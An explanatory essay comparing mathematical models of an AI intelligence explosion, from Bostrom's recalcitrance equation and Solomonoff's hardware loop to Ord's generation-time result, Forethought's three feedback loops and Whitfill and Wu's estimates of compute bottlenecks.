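In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad objects that Bostrom based his assumptions on the history of chips and got that history wrong. Thorstad argues that the research effort was far from constant, and that doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't make a computer twice as intelligent.

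Benthall noticed that Bostrom had left out the possibility that recalcitrance rises with intelligence. A system might make the easy improvements first and then have to search longer for each new one. Benthall's version of the equation is

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\alpha_o I + \beta_o}{\alpha_r I + \beta_r}$$

The numerator is optimization power, which comes partly from the system itself (α<sub>o</sub>*I*) and partly from people (β<sub>o</sub>). The denominator is recalcitrance, which now also grows with *I*. Once *I* is large, the two β terms hardly matter and *I* cancels out, so the growth rate settles at α<sub>o</sub>/α<sub>r</sub> and intelligence rises by the same amount each year.

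Felten reached nearly the same result in his post for Princeton's CITP comparing machine design with chess. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its logarithm, then after time *T* it is roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which he calls "barely more than linear".

The table shows how strongly growth depends on recalcitrance. In each row, the system does all its own design work and initially gains 10% a month.

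| Recalcitrance | Growth per month | Time to reach 1,000 times the starting level |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | 0.1 × *I*² | 10 months |
| Stays constant | 0.1 × *I* | 5.8 years |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | 0.1 | About 830 years |

All of these systems improve at the same rate at first, so nobody could tell from an early measurement which would explode. Ord makes the same point about models of this kind in general, that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out that an explosion is under way unless we already know the form of the equation. Benthall did think that recalcitrance would become prohibitively high for at least one essential skill, prediction, because of limits on accuracy, speed and priors, but he granted that his argument wasn't decisive.

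Not all of Bostrom's reasons for expecting low recalcitrance concern hardware or design. One was that a system trained on a small collection of text could improve by absorbing the whole Library of Congress, which would be a gain from more data. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress and that its knowledge has taken us only so far. But no person has read more than a tiny part of it, and Swanson formed his hypothesis about fish oil by combining papers that had been in libraries for years.

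### Solomonoff's hardware loop

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop that needs no improvement in the design of the AI. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years as long as researchers keep working on them. AI researchers take over the work, and run on the computers they are improving. Each doubling then halves the time until the next one:

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \dots = 4 \text{ years}$$

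After four years there would have been infinitely many doublings. The researchers would do unlimited work, though they would be no cleverer than when they began. This is the purest example of the trained-mind reading and of what Chalmers calls a speed explosion.

Moravec later showed that infinitely many rounds can fit into a finite time even if speed doesn't double in every round. If the *n*th generation of machines is *n*² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 2 years, 6 months, less than 3 months and so on, for a total of about 3.3 years. If it is only *n* times as fast, the rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and their total grows without limit.

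Increasingly difficult research alone would only slightly delay Solomonoff's loop. If each doubling takes 14% more work than the last, as Thorstad's eighteenfold figure implies, the infinite speedup arrives after about 4.7 years instead of 4.

A minimum time for each round makes a much greater difference. However fast the researchers think, someone has to fit the new technology into a factory and make the chips. Suppose each doubling therefore takes at least six months. The first three doublings take 3.5 years, and another 13 fit into the remaining 6.5 years of a decade. After these 16 doublings, computers are about 65,000 times as fast. Without the loop, there would be five doublings in a decade, making computers 32 times as fast. The six-month minimum rules out the singularity in year four, but the loop still makes computers about 2,000 times as fast as they would otherwise have been.

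### Ord's result about generation time

Most mathematical models of an explosion treat improvement as continuous, as if each tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. Ord instead models separate rounds, since a new AI system can't help design its successor until it exists. If round *n* takes time *T<sub>n</sub>* and raises capability by Δ*A<sub>n</sub>*, capability becomes infinite in a finite time only if both of these hold:

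$$\sum T_n < \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum \Delta A_n = \infty$$

For an intelligence explosion, the rounds must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the gains must add up to more than any fixed amount. Very large gains can't make up for rounds that stay too long. Suppose round *n* takes 1/*n* years. These times add up without limit, so only finitely many rounds happen by any date, and capability stays finite even if each round multiplies it by an enormous factor. Now suppose round *n* takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years, which is only slightly shorter. These times add up to about 100 years, and capability becomes infinite by then even if round *n* adds only 1/*n*.

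Growth can still be extremely fast when every round takes the same time. If capability starts at 1 and each one-year round adds the square of its current value, capability rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million over five years.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could shrink towards zero. A new harness might take seconds to design, but better training takes months, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He expects that progress would speed up as AI took over the work, continue for a while at a fast but steady exponential rate, and then level off. He also warns that an explosion doesn't have to be infinite to be dangerous. If AI research went ten times as fast as it would with people alone, it would make a decade of progress every year. This scenario doesn't require the sustained, accelerating growth for which Thorstad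 demands extraordinary evidence.

It is also easy to mistake what is growing in these models. Several recent ones use

$$\text{AI labour} = \text{computing power} \times \text{efficiency}$$

Doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many copies, or the same number at twice the speed, but doesn't make them more intelligent. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and thinks it may be a lower bound on what would happen, because AI systems could also spend some of their time making AI more intelligent. The models don't cover that process. A million competent researchers might find a much better design or many small efficiency gains.

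### Three feedback loops

Forethought distinguishes three loops by the kind of work AI takes over. The loops increase *effective compute*, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it.

| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, training data, run-time methods | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup> |
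| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to update factories and make the new chips | 65% | 10<sup>6</sup> |
| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build factories | 80% | 10<sup>5</sup> using energy captured on Earth |

The percentages are rough guesses at whether each loop would accelerate on its own, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation. The guess is 75% for the software and chip-technology loops together and 90% for all three. The chip-production loop is the most likely to accelerate because robots that can build factories can also build more robots. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as much, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. But this loop is the slowest to get going, while the software loop is the quickest and the least likely to accelerate.

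Software might therefore improve quickly for a few months, perhaps a thousandfold, and then stall until industry catches up. Forethought says that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced an advance about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. If that relationship holds, the software loop could produce about four such advances before reaching its limits.

The figure of 10<sup>12</sup> for software is mostly an estimate of how much more efficient learning could become. Forethought assumes that the first AI as capable as a top human expert would take about 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train, while a person's learning takes the equivalent of about 10<sup>24</sup>. Matching the brain would therefore make training 100,000 times as efficient. The remaining factor of ten million is a very uncertain guess about how far software could surpass the brain. Forethought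 therefore expects a machine that rewrites its own code to improve largely by learning more efficiently, and not by reasoning alone.

That learning would also slow the loop. Bostrom thought the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence might take minutes, hours or days. Forethought now considers this very unlikely, because computing power is limited and new models take about three months to train.

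### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

A company with a million AI researchers but no extra chips might not get far, because it has to test their ideas by training networks. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, enough research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage limits progress however many researchers there are.

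For example, suppose labour and computing power matter equally at first, and AI then increases the supply of labour a hundredfold. With an elasticity of 2, research effort rises about 30-fold on the same chips. With an elasticity of 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and even an infinite number of researchers could do no more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu gathered data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They reasoned that if computing power can easily replace labour, companies will buy a lot more of it per employee when it becomes cheap compared with wages. Their equation was

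$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{computing power}}{\text{staff}}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of computing power}}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where σ is the elasticity. They estimated it at 2.58, which means that when wages rise by 10% compared with the price of computing power, companies use about 28% more computing power per employee. On this estimate, a shortage of chips need not prevent a software explosion.

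But researchers may need experiments nearly as large as the leading models, not just computing power. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A value below zero is impossible in their model, but the data are consistent with zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The estimates disagree because computing power became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of an operation falls tenfold but the leading models use a thousand times as many operations, an experiment at the scale of those models costs a hundred times as much. Over the period, companies' spending on computing grew faster than their spending on wages. If they were buying computing power, its share of spending rose as it got cheaper, which suggests that it could replace staff. But if they were buying large experiments,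 they spent more on them even as they became more expensive, which suggests that companies couldn't do without them.

Neither estimate is very secure. Both rest on only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for the computing power used for research. They relied on a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that this assumption could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

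If the lower estimate is right, a software explosion with a fixed supply of chips would be possible only if each discovery made the next ones much easier to find. But then human researchers could have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If discoveries don't get easier in this way, the feedback loop would have to include producing more or better chips.

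Better researchers might get around a shortage of computing power by learning more from small experiments. If an experiment with a thousandth of the computing power predicted the result of a large one, a company could run a thousand times as many. This probably works for many improvements, but small experiments would have understated the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which was much greater at large scale.

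### AI systems that already work on AI

AI has begun to contribute to AI research, but its measurable effects have so far been modest. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of that size. Ord mentions AI systems that have found better rules for adjusting weights and faster ways to multiply matrices, the operation that takes up most of a network's computation.

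Even if AI did a large share of the research work, the speedup would be limited because the rest would take as long as before. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly, research would go only a third faster. To double the pace this way, AI would have to take over work that now fills at least half the time, and it will probably take over the easier tasks first.

### Which loops pass through training

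A trained model can move to a faster chip as soon as the chip is ready. The chip-technology and chip-production loops can therefore supply more and faster AI labour without anyone training a new model. Some software improvements also don't change the weights, such as a better harness or a more efficient way to run the same network.

Developers usually have to train a new model to get a more intelligent one, whether the improvement comes from a new architecture, a new learning algorithm or a larger network. Better chips also contribute to intelligence mainly through training, by making it practical to train larger networks or to train them for longer. Whitfill and Wu note that explosive growth in efficiency would bring explosive growth in intelligence only if AI keeps becoming more intelligent without limit as developers put more effective compute into training.

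The loops also need different data. Forethought expects AI companies to automate their own research first, partly because they can generate the data for it themselves. Chip research is harder to automate because much of the knowledge passes from one specialist to another at companies that don't build AI, and because researchers have to test new hardware in the physical world. An AI system can't take over the specialists' work until it has learned what they know, and it can't learn that just by running faster. Ord also lists missing training data among the things that could stop an explosion early, because even a very intelligent system could have had no way to learn certain skills.

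Better software might shorten training too. If the first generation took three months to train and each later one took 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many generations would fit into two and a half years. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum well before that. If the minimum were three months, the 49 rounds of 10% gains in Chalmers's example would take about twelve years. If each round doubled intelligence instead, seven rounds would be enough and would take less than two years.
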